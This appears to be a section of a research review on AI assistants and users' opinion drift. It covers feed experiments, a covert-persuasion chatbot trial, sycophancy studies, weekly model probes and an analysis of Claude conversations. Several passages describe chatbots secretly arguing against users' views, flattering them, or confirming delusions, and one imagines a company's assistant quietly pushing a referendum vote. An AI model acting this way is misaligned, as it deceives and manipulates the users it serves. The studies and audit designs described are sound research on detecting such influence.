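Meta was also changing its ordinary feed during the experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the original paper on the chronological feed for not reporting 63 emergency changes, some of which made untrustworthy news less visible after the election. The original paper had found 40.9% less content from untrustworthy sources in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around the time of the changes. The algorithm may therefore have looked better at filtering out misinformation than it normally was.

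Jackson (2024) reports in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that the original researchers stood by their methods and results. They replied that they had warned their findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the original paper said a different ranking system might give different results, but argue that this caveat doesn't address a comparison group whose feed changed partway through the study.

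The objection seems stronger for the results on what people saw than for those on their opinions. The experiment began on 24 September, and the average survey response came about six weeks later, in early November. Bagchi and colleagues date the improvement in news quality from 3 November, so many participants had probably used the earlier algorithm for most of the time before they answered the survey. This isn't certain, because the exact dates of most of the changes aren't public. Jackson, who co-wrote a leaked congressional memo describing 12 of the changes, reports that Meta reversed some changes in late November and early December, before the experiment ended.

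### How secure is the X result?

The evidence for the shift on X comes from about 1,200 people, randomly assigned to groups of 626 and 580. Several individual outcomes have p-values between 0.02 and 0.03, which would be weak evidence if the researchers had picked them from a long list. The combined index is more convincing, with a p-value of 0.004, but its confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21 SD, so the true effect could be as small as a third of the estimate or nearly twice as large.

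Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. In a group of this size, an estimate had to reach about 0.08 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, the experiment would have detected it only about one time in five, and any estimate large enough to be significant would have been too high. Researchers planning a similar study of an assistant should therefore choose a sample large enough to detect effects smaller than 0.12 SD.

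Imperfect compliance is less of a threat to the finding, because people who ignore their assignment make the two groups more alike, which usually makes an effect look smaller. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and data from the browser extension showed that 89% of those who ran it were on their assigned feed. About 22% of participants dropped out before the final survey, at almost the same rate for both feeds, and the researchers' checks suggest that dropout didn't produce the result.

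Participants knew which feed they were using and that the study was about X's newsfeed, so some might have guessed what the researchers expected. That wouldn't easily explain the asymmetry, since people who switched the algorithm off had much the same clues and reported no change.

The experiment also covers only one platform in one summer. X could have changed its algorithm during those seven weeks without telling anyone. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to a chronological feed using records of who had retweeted whom. In about a third of the months it simulated, the switch increased engagement instead of reducing it. Although this result concerns engagement rather than opinions, it is a reason to repeat feed experiments at different times.

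Even if the shift is real, the experiment doesn't show why X's algorithm favoured conservative posts. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), suggests that the most engaging political content was conservative at the time, so the change in attitudes may have been a by-product. Gauthier and colleagues cite research showing that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, before Elon Musk owned the company. But a feed that deliberately promoted its owner's views could have produced the same shift.

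### Applying the design to assistants

An experiment on assistants could copy the two-way design. Researchers would recruit people who don't use an assistant and people who have used one for a year, then randomly assign some of each group to use it for the next few months. If the new users' opinions moved and the opinions of long-time users who stopped didn't move back, the result would resemble the one on X. Researchers could also randomly switch on an assistant's memory for some people who have always kept it off. Those people may be unusual, though, as X users who had chosen the chronological feed were.

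An assistant has no list of followed accounts, so a shift in users' opinions would have to last in some other way. People might remember the arguments or keep reading a newspaper that the assistant recommended. The assistant's memory could also help preserve their new views by adapting later answers to them. But memory stores information about the user and, unlike a followed activist, it doesn't supply new arguments, so it may be more likely to keep people's views the same than to move them further in one direction.

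To test the role of memory, researchers could let participants use an assistant for several months, then delete its stored memories of a random half of them and let everyone continue. If opinions in that half gradually returned toward those of non-users while the other half's stayed the same, memory was helping to maintain the shift. If neither group's opinions moved back, the shift probably didn't depend on memory.

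Assistants may also expose people to much less politics than feeds do. About half of the posts in X's algorithmic feed were political, and users saw them without asking, whereas many people rarely raise politics with an assistant. Recording how often participants discuss politics with the assistant would help researchers tell whether a small effect comes from weak influence or from few political conversations.

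The X experiment didn't need the company's help because every user could choose between the two feeds. Participants earned only $2.50 for keeping to their assigned feed and returning for the final survey. Researchers could similarly pay people to keep an assistant's memory off or to use a rival assistant, but they would have to rely mostly on participants' word that they had complied, as Gauthier and colleagues did. Meta's cooperation allowed larger samples and direct control of the feed, but outsiders had to rely on the company to tell them what else it had changed.

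Independent researchers can change a feed in ways the company's own settings don't allow. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment that reranked 1,256 participants' X feeds in real time, without X's involvement. The researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. Moving those posts up or down the feed changed how participants felt about the parties, although switching X's own algorithm on or off had not. A similar tool could edit an assistant's answers before people read them, for example by adding an argument the assistant left out. If users who saw the edited answers shifted less than users who saw the originals, the omission probably caused part of the shift.

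## Experiments with chatbots over days and weeks

Kalla's eight-week field experiment is the closest anyone has come to testing slow, hidden persuasion by a chatbot that people use for ordinary purposes. Whenever a conversation turned to an economic policy, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view.

Compared with an unmodified chatbot, this shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. One openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD. Kalla registered the plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

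The hidden arguments always opposed people's starting views, so Kalla could measure movement away from those views without shifts to the left and right canceling out. The open conversation group showed that people in this experiment could change their minds about this policy and that the survey could detect it. Without that group, a result near zero might only have meant that nobody changes their mind about this policy.

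The estimate for hidden persuasion is quite uncertain. If Kalla's 3,160 participants were split equally between the three groups and everyone answered the final survey, each group had about 1,053 people. The difference between two groups would then have a standard error of about 0.044 SD and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.05 to 0.12 SD. Adjusting for participants' initial opinions would narrow the interval to about −0.02 to 0.09 SD if those opinions correlate 0.8 with the later ones. These intervals are calculated from the group sizes above and aren't Kalla's own.

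Both intervals include zero, so the hidden arguments may have had no effect. Both also fall well short of 0.36, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between hidden and open persuasion. The wider interval just reaches 0.12 SD, the shift that Gauthier and colleagues found after seven weeks with X's algorithm switched on.

Timing could explain part of the gap. A hidden argument might have come up in the second week and faded by the eighth, while the open conversation came last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o argue with people in the UK and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. David Rand, who worked on several of these experiments, said in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that about half remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. At those rates, a shift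 of 0.36 SD would fall to between 0.12 and 0.18 SD after a month, which is still at least three times the hidden effect. Fading therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

### If the topic rarely comes up

People mostly don't use chatbots to discuss economic policy. The average of 0.034 SD covers everyone in the group, including anyone who never mentioned the policy and so never saw a hidden argument. Estimating the effect of the arguments themselves requires knowing how many people saw one.

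| Share of participants who raised the policy | Average shift among those who raised it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 SD |
| 50% | 0.068 SD |
| 20% | 0.17 SD |
| 10% | 0.34 SD |

If only a tenth of participants raised the policy, the hidden arguments were about as persuasive as the open conversation, and the average effect was small because so few people heard them. If everyone raised it, the arguments were weak. The average is the same in both cases, but the implications differ for someone who talks about politics with a chatbot every day.

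Kalla's design offers a clean way to tell them apart. Until someone mentions the policy, the arguing chatbot should behave just like the unmodified one, so the hidden instruction can't affect who ever mentions the policy. An analyst could therefore leave out everyone in both groups who never mentioned it and compare the rest, while keeping the benefit of random assignment. Comparing people by how often they mentioned the policy would be less reliable, because people the chatbot keeps arguing with may stop bringing it up.

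If Kalla learned people's prior views from a survey, the survey questions might also have prompted some of them to bring up the policy. Placing the relevant question among 30 others would make this less likely.

### How many people a trial needs

An effect as small as 0.034 SD is very expensive to detect. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

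where d is the true effect in standard deviations. An estimate has to lie 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. Adding 0.84 standard errors means that 80% of studies of this size would pass that threshold, which is what researchers mean by 80% *power*. The 2 is there because both groups contribute sampling error. Since the formula squares d, an effect half as large needs four times as many people.

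Asking participants' opinions before a trial reduces the number of people it needs. If opinions before and after the trial have a correlation of r, the earlier opinions account for a share r² of the variation in the later ones, and the trial needs only 1 − r² times as many people. With a correlation of 0.8, it needs 36% as many.

| True effect | Where it comes from | People per group | With a baseline correlation of 0.8 |
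|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD | Kalla's open conversation | 120 | 45 |
| 0.30 SD | The smallest effect *Tailored to you* planned for | 175 | 65 |
| 0.12 SD | Switching on X's algorithm | 1,100 | 390 |
| 0.034 SD | Kalla's hidden arguments | 13,600 | 4,900 |

With about 1,053 people per group, Kalla's experiment had roughly a 12% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.034 SD, or 25% with a good baseline measure. It was far too small to distinguish a tiny effect of hidden argument from none, but large enough to show, as Kalla claims, that the effect is much smaller than that of an open conversation.

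A baseline survey whose answers have a correlation of 0.8 with the final answers reduces the number of people needed by 8,700 per group, so it is nearly always worth including. Averaging several questions about the same policy helps to reach that correlation. Recruiters also need to allow for dropout. If 22% of people leave, as they did in the experiment on X, a trial that needs 4,900 people per group at the end has to start with about 6,300.

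Restricting the analysis to people who raised the topic can further reduce the number of participants needed. Suppose a fifth of participants raise it and the hidden arguments move them by 0.17 SD. Averaged over everyone, the effect is only 0.034 SD, and detecting it takes 13,600 people per group. If the analysis includes only those who raised the topic, about 540 of them are enough in each group, which means recruiting 2,700 people per group. An experimenter would need access to the conversations and participants' consent.

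### Turning to a chatbot instead of a friend

Trials lasting days or weeks have found clearer shifts in a different kind of preference, namely whom people want to talk to. These shifts matter to an audit partly because a company may profit from them. Someone who would rather ask a chatbot than a friend will use the chatbot more, and may have fewer friends around to tell them when it is wrong.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested whether flattery has this effect. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged the user's views, or no chatbot. People in the chatbot groups discussed a personal matter, such as a relationship or a career decision, every other day for three weeks. The sycophantic chatbot affirmed the user's opinions and reasoning, while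 the neutral one offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. All three chatbots had the same instructions about tone and style.

The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group. The first and third rows show how much people preferred friends and family to the chatbot.

| Outcome after three weeks | Sycophantic compared with neutral | Difference in SD |
|---|---|---|
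| Preference for close friends and family over the chatbot as advisers | 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 compared with 5.70 | 0.20 |
| How much better people understood them than the chatbot did | 0.13 points compared with 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Time spent with others | No significant difference | 0.03 |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference | 0.01 |

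People in the sycophantic group enjoyed their social lives slightly less but saw others just as much. Ibrahim and colleagues had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so this finding needs replication more than the finding about advice.

The result about advice is also fairly uncertain. By the formula above, detecting an effect of 0.19 SD with 80% power takes 435 people per group. This trial had about 341 per group, which gave it about a 70% chance of detecting an effect that size, though weekly surveys may have added some precision. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.34 SD.

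Ibrahim and colleagues also examined why preferences shifted. Feeling understood by the chatbot accounted statistically for 59% of the shift in whom people would ask for advice, finding it helpful for 48%, and being in a better mood for 34%. These figures add up to 141%, so they overlap and can't be separate causes. They also rest on correlations, because the researchers assigned people to chatbots but couldn't control whether they felt understood.

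Users' certainty didn't explain the shift. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt surer of their perspectives than people with the challenging one, but not significantly surer than people with the neutral one. This is mildly reassuring about drift, since the usual worry is that constant agreement entrenches people's views. However, the topics were personal dilemmas, and views on political issues such as immigration may respond differently.

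Evidence on political views is mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI left people with more extreme political views. But in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told a chatbot to strengthen or weaken people's stated views on issues including housing and immigration. Conversations meant to weaken a view made people less confident in it for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that the chatbot could make anyone more confident. This may be because people who already feel strongly don't have much room to move up a confidence scale.

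That result also suggests measuring how sure people are of their answers in experiments like Kalla's. After eight weeks of counterarguments, a person might give the same answer as before but be less sure of it, and a survey that asks only for people's position on a policy would miss that change.

In another study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels, then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging chatbot tended to praise its objectivity. A company that tuned its assistant to win such comparisons could unintentionally shift its users' preferences about whom to confide in.

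#### People who didn't ask for a chatbot

Surveys show that people who confide in chatbots like doing so, but those people chose to confide in a chatbot. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) separated the choice to talk to an AI from the experience of doing so. Participants recalled a recent emotional event and said whether they would prefer to discuss it with a person or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the next.

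Before the conversation, participants expected another person to be more supportive than an AI (by 0.43 SD) but also more judgmental (by 0.71 SD). Afterward, only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a person's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had asked for a person.

Uneven exclusions are unlikely to have created this result. The researchers dropped conversations in which either side sent fewer than three messages, among other exclusions, and in total lost about 11% of the people assigned to an AI and 22% of those sharing with a person. Strangers who barely reply are bad listeners, so dropping their conversations probably made human support look better than it was.

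Shi and colleagues then analyzed a longer, 28-day study of 981 people, for which OpenAI provided access to the conversations. Participants talked to an AI for five minutes a day about personal matters, non-personal matters or whatever they liked. Their preferences about whom to approach with personal issues shifted from people toward AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

The experiments with random assignment are stronger evidence than the month-long study, because everyone in that study talked to an AI and chose how much to reveal. Someone already warming to the idea of confiding in an AI may both reveal more and report a greater preference for doing so a month later. The month-long study probably uses the same participants as the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

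The finding about personal conversations matters for audits because a tester who spends a month asking an assistant for recipes could easily miss a change that appears only when users discuss their marriages.

### Repeated use and personalisation

Memory might make these shifts larger, since an assistant that remembers someone's divorce can seem more like a friend. Google DeepMind's trial, *Tailored to you*, tested this on 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days.

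In one group, the chatbot kept nothing between sessions. In another, it received a summary of the user's earlier conversations, and this summary grew each day. In the third, it had a written portrait of the user from the start. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the portraits from users' answers to a survey about their personality, hobbies and life events, which took a median of 26 minutes to complete. For example, it turned a high score for "need for cognition" into "likes mental challenges".

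Participants came to view the chatbot more favourably, due more to repeated use than to personalisation. The personalised groups did differ in how much they disclosed and how receptive they were to advice, and the pattern depended on whether the personalisation came from memory or the survey. The researchers also report that getting advice from AI can affect how willing people say they are to seek it from other people.

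The study can measure the effect of repeated use more precisely than the effect of personalisation. For repeated use, the researchers can compare all 992 people's answers with their own answers from a few days earlier. If answers on different days have a correlation of 0.5, the average change has a standard error of about 0.03 SD. For personalisation, they have to compare groups of about 330 different people, which gives a standard error of about 0.08 SD. An effect of 0.1 SD would therefore be obvious as a change over time but would usually go unnoticed as a difference between groups.

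The researchers planned for 380 people per group to detect effects of 0.30 SD or more with at least 90% power, after correcting for the number of tests. That target is reasonable for a five-day trial, but it means that a null result for personalisation does not rule out an effect as large as that of flattery in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial.

The chatbots in that trial kept no memory between conversations, yet people felt increasingly understood over three weeks, especially by the sycophantic one. This suggests that memory isn't necessary for the effect. An auditor who only compares an assistant with memory on and off, as the Princeton team did for election answers, could therefore miss the main way it changes how people feel about it.

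During a two-day pilot with 119 people, researchers noticed the Google DeepMind chatbot escalating the emotional content of conversations, so they changed the instructions for every group to prevent this. The change was ethical and probably made the chatbot safer in that respect, but it also means the trial can't show how the first version would have affected people over five days.

### Do small shifts add up?

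Kalla concludes from these results that survey experiments probably overstate the risk AI persuasion poses to democracy, because chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Mitchell and colleagues raised the opposite possibility, that small effects compound, as did the press release for the experiment on AI-written history.

Eight weeks is long enough to put some limits on compounding. The following calculations treat it as two months and take Kalla's estimate of 0.034 SD as exact. If each month of hidden argument adds the same amount and nothing fades, the total after a year is about 0.20 SD, a substantial change and more than half the effect of the open conversation. If 40% of the accumulated shift instead survives from one month to the next, roughly as in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, each month adds 0.024 SD and the total never exceeds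 about 0.04 SD, however long the person keeps using the chatbot.

The second case seems more likely, because the evidence for fading is fairly good and nobody has shown that political shifts from a chatbot accumulate over months. But the survival rate comes from people who had one conversation and then presumably heard nothing more from that chatbot. A person whose assistant repeats the same argument every two weeks may forget less. To settle this, researchers would have to survey people several times during the eight weeks and track how their opinions change.

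*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 770 adults in Italy to one of four models for four weekly conversations about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. After each conversation, participants reported how far it had changed their views. In principle, this design could measure drift, but no group went without a chatbot, and people are poor judges of what has influenced them. The researchers also told the models to point out fallacies in participants' arguments and never to let them change the subject. The final dataset includes 29% of the 2,644 people who registered. It may be more useful for comparing the four models than for measuring drift.

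Ibrahim and colleagues took repeated measurements and found mixed evidence on whether effects accumulate. The shift in whom people would ask for advice appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like levelling off than compounding. The feeling of being understood kept growing, while most other reactions to the conversations, including mood and certainty, stayed flat or declined slightly. So the best evidence of accumulation concerns how people feel about the chatbot, not what they think about anything else.

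### What people would choose to hear

Kalla's argument about choice needs separate evidence, because the experiment assigned people to either hidden or open persuasion and didn't let anyone turn down a chatbot with an agenda. The result does support the narrower claim that a chatbot that tries to persuade only when the subject comes up has much less effect than one that has someone's full attention for a whole conversation.

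The UK AI Security Institute found in June 2026 that AI systems moved people's views about 5 points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use such a persuader, we should be able to see it working by now, and we can't. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also doubts that persuasive ability translates easily into influence outside a study.

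The absence of visible effects is decent evidence against large effects, but only weak evidence against effects of the size Kalla measured. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so it couldn't reliably detect a 1-point shift in a country's views on a tax. Identifying the cause would be even harder, since people whose assistant had changed their views would think they had made up their own minds.

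People also sometimes ask chatbots for political advice, and then no one has to make them listen. According to the CITP Blog, estimates of AI use for election information may leave out AI-generated summaries in search engines, which 65% of Americans say they see at least sometimes. Those summaries reach people who only meant to search the web. The autocomplete experiments shifted writers' opinions without an openly persuasive conversation, although the researchers chose the essay topic in those experiments too.

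Kalla's chatbot waited for the policy to come up, which makes the experiment a realistic test of a cautious manipulator. A company could also instruct its assistant to raise the policy unprompted, which would probably persuade more people but get caught sooner.

### One point across a billion users

Another reply to Kalla is that 1 percentage point of a billion users is 10 million people. The multiplication is correct, but the result needs several adjustments before it can be used to estimate an effect on an election or a referendum.

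Kalla's chatbot argued against each person's own view, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. If the two shifts were equal in size, total support would stay about the same. Anyone who wanted to change the outcome would have to argue for the same side with everyone, and would probably have little effect on people already on that side, as in the 2024 election experiments.

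In a hypothetical referendum, 10 million voters are evenly split. A company's assistant quietly argues for a yes vote, and a quarter of the voters on each side use it regularly, including 1.25 million no voters. A 1-point effect would turn 12,500 of them into yes voters, or about 0.1% of the electorate. Each switch takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other, so the margin would change by 25,000 votes. An effect of this size would decide only a very close referendum.

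The uncertainty scales up too. The narrower of the two intervals for Kalla's estimate corresponds to about −0.5 to 2.5 points, so the assistant could win over as many as 31,000 voters or put off as many as 6,000. Multiplying by a very large number of users widens the range in absolute terms but doesn't show whether the effect is positive or negative.

By comparison, after the open conversations in the 2024 and 2025 election experiments, about one in 10 participants in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, said they would vote differently because of them. Vanguard quotes Rand's own caution that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes". If a twentieth of those "no" voters willingly had such a conversation, and one in 10 of them switched, 6,250 people would change their vote. That is half as many as eight weeks of hidden argument would move among all 1.25 million.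 How often people choose to argue politics with an assistant therefore matters about as much as how persuasive the assistant is.

Nobody has yet combined the two kinds of trial, although users' growing sense of being understood in one might well affect how far they are persuaded in the other. Researchers could give people either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot for three weeks, then have the same chatbot openly argue with everyone about a tax. If opinions moved further in the sycophantic group, that would suggest an assistant could make its users easier to persuade without ever mentioning politics. Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between the groups would take about 1,570 people in each, or 565 with a good baseline measure.

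## Repeated probes of models and logs of real conversations

Researchers can also look for drift without running an experiment. They can ask assistants the same questions week after week and see whether the answers change, or read people's past conversations with assistants.

### The same 200 questions every week

In *Changing Tunes* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Nogueira and colleagues wrote 200 questions based on real changes in regulation, covering 12 political topics. They asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI these questions once a week for 36 weeks.

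The models generally stayed neutral, but their answers drifted slightly to the right. The shifts varied in size by topic and model, and they often coincided with the release of a new version. The models also hedged more over time. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (2026) found a similar shift in 4,000 answers from different versions of GPT, with newer versions appearing less left-leaning.

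The hedging may explain part of the drift. Most studies find that models start out left of centre, and a left-leaning answer that becomes vaguer moves to the right on a left-right scale. Events could explain some of it too. For example, an answer about the effects of tariffs should change when new evidence comes out, whichever side it favours.

"Often coincided" is also hard to interpret without knowing how often companies release new versions. Suppose a company releases one every six weeks, and an auditor counts any shift that occurs in the week of a release, the week before, or the week after. Half of all weeks would then count, so half of the shifts would coincide with a release by chance.

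### What a weekly schedule can miss

For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations the same questions twice a day for 30 days, from 13 September to 12 October 2026. He used their consumer interfaces, always in a new temporary chat. The chatbots scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by recent US presidents from −5 to +5, and those of 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. They also rated their confidence in each score from 1 to 5.

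Three of the services changed during the month:

| Chatbot | Dates | Change in its answers | What a user could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's Vibe | From 27 September onward | Average confidence about presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92, and scores moved closer to zero | Changes to the menu options |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | Five days between 15 and 21 September | Share of presidential actions scored zero rose from 1% or less to 8% | Nothing |
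| Claude Sonnet 5 | Six days between 18 and 24 September | Comments were 16% longer, and reforms scored slightly lower | A later knowledge cutoff, if the user asked for it |

A weekly probe on Thursdays or Sundays would have missed the change in Opus. On any other day, it would have produced one odd result that an auditor might have dismissed as noise.

Vasilyev's results also show how easily an auditor could create the appearance of drift. Two answers from the same chatbot on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on the 11-point scale. Answers from consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, probably because Vasilyev shuffled the list of questions each day. Over the next 24 days, the difference grew by a similar amount, another 0.06 to 0.14 points, for every chatbot except Mistral's.

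Stable answers can still be slanted. On average, all five configurations scored the actions of the Obama and Biden administrations positively and those of both Trump administrations negatively. Vasilyev points out that this agreement doesn't make the scores right, since models trained on similar data may share errors. A constant slant would not appear as a change in a repeated probe, but it could still keep influencing users.

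### The case for a permanent record

In August 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published a proposal for monitoring of this kind on a much larger scale. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue that one-off audits are not enough, because assistants change without notice and their answers usually disappear. If nobody asked an assistant a particular question last year, nobody can find out now how it would have answered then.

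*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* compares archived answers from Grok 3, collected in February 2026, with answers from Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its first answers to a question about abortion. When users pressed it a second time, it answered liberals more often than anyone else, including 68% of moderately liberal users. Grok 3 is no longer available, so a researcher starting today couldn't collect those answers.

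*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes Metaxa and Engler's own system, AI Watchman. Every week, it asks models about 421 social issues, using questions drawn from over 3,000 Wikipedia pages, and records when they refuse to answer. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 began refusing more questions about abortion. Its refusal rate returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that the timing doesn't prove a link between the debate and the refusals, but without the weekly record, probably nobody outside OpenAI would have known about the change.

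#### How a record could help causal research

Metaxa and Engler mainly argue that a record would make causal studies possible. If a survey found that one assistant's users had turned against a carbon tax in March, researchers would need to know how that assistant had been answering questions about the tax that month. With a record, they could check whether its answers had changed beforehand and whether rival assistants' answers had changed too. They could also compare users' opinions before and after a model update.

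A record of an assistant's past answers would also supply realistic material for experiments. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) collected answers from twelve models almost daily during the campaign. It did not measure their effect on voters, but it suggests showing the saved answers to participants in a controlled study. Researchers could randomly assign people to read an assistant's answers from before or after a sudden change. This would test the effect of a real change, whereas most experiments use a slant that researchers wrote into the assistant's instructions.

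But the record isn't enough for a causal study, because it contains answers only to the monitor's questions, not to users' questions, and has no data on users' opinions. Metaxa and Engler list personalisation among the reasons for monitoring, yet monitors can't detect it by asking weekly questions from an account with no history. They would have to ask some of their questions through volunteers' accounts, as the Princeton researchers did.

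The number of answers needed is another obstacle. Metaxa and Engler recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times per round because answers vary. Asking three models 200 questions 20 times each per round would produce 432,000 answers over 36 weekly rounds, or about 4.4 million over a year of daily rounds.

Tracking the average across many questions takes fewer repeats of each question than tracking a single answer. If answers to the same question have a standard deviation of 1 point, asking each of the 200 questions once gives an average with a standard error of 0.07 points, while asking a single question 20 times leaves a standard error of 0.22 points. A monitor could therefore ask every question once a day to track overall slant, and repeat only a short list of important questions.

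### Assistants that change their position mid-conversation

Most probes start with a new chat, so they measure an assistant's position at the beginning of a conversation. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model for its view, had it complete a long task, and then asked again in the same session.

In two of the tasks, another model argued with the tested model for up to ten rounds about moral dilemmas or whether to answer a risky request. In the other two, the tested model read long political texts or researched a political topic online, without anyone trying to persuade it. The table shows how often its stated view changed.

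| Model | Debate | Persuasion with information | Reading | Online research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |

These figures probably include some answers that would have changed anyway if the researchers had just asked the question twice. The debates also used questions that different models tend to disagree on, so the rates may be lower for questions with more settled answers.

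Geng and colleagues also gave the models practical tasks in which the choice implied a view, such as whether to order plastic cutlery. These choices changed as well. In longer conversations, the models' stated views shifted mostly in the first few rounds, while their choices kept changing in later rounds. An auditor who only asks an assistant for its opinion could therefore conclude too early that it has stopped changing.

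An assistant's opinions can change along with the user's during a conversation. Someone who argues against a carbon tax for weeks in one long conversation may weaken the assistant's objections, then find its later answers reassuring. If the two end up agreeing, the final messages don't show whose opinion changed. An auditor could copy the conversation at several points, ask the assistant for its view of the tax in each copy, and survey the user at the same points.

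### What 1.5 million Claude conversations contained

AI companies can read far more real conversations than outsiders can. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, those in which users handed over moral judgements to Claude, and those in which users handed over personal decisions or actions, such as what to write to a partner.

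The analysis had three main steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three problems.
3. Opus described the conversations it had rated, and software grouped similar descriptions. The researchers read summaries of the groups, which protected users' privacy.

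A conversation counted as a severe risk to someone's picture of reality if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot or supplied made-up information. This happened in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two problems were rarer at the severe level. In 0.048% of all conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as thanking Claude for opening their eyes. The researchers consider this a lower bound, since people may adopt a belief without mentioning it.

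The problems were most common in conversations about personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three, compared with about 5% for society and culture, 5% for health, and less than 1% for software development. Software made up around 40% of all conversations, so the overall average is a poor measure of the risk to someone who mainly uses Claude to discuss their marriage.

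When Claude risked distorting a user's picture of reality, it usually did so by agreeing with them, and rarely by inventing facts. Users typically brought a suspicion, asked for confirmation and built on the reply. This suggests that an assistant may strengthen people's existing beliefs more often than it gives them new ones. The conversations can't show whether those beliefs would have faded without Claude's support.

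The rates are less precise than they look. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but by that measure "moderate" would count as agreeing with "severe". When a problem is rare, even a tiny error rate can distort the result. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating to 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations, those errors would account for about two thirds of the reported 0.076%. The first step also missed just over 10% of the conversations it should have kept.

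#### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe rating for any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was true across subjects, so the difference wasn't due only to people rating conversations about relationships more generously.

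Users also rated conversations higher than average when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. They gave lower ratings when they had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, often because they regretted what they had done, such as sending a message Claude had drafted. This difference makes sense because people can't object to a false belief they haven't recognised as false.

The researchers don't know how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply, so the ratings don't prove that users prefer to be misled. The pattern is still worrying because companies use human preferences to train assistants. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a *preference model*, which companies use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. On 360 invented prompts designed to bring out these problems, choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common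 problematic answers were. This result is better than the thumbs data might suggest, but it also means this kind of training wouldn't remove the problem.

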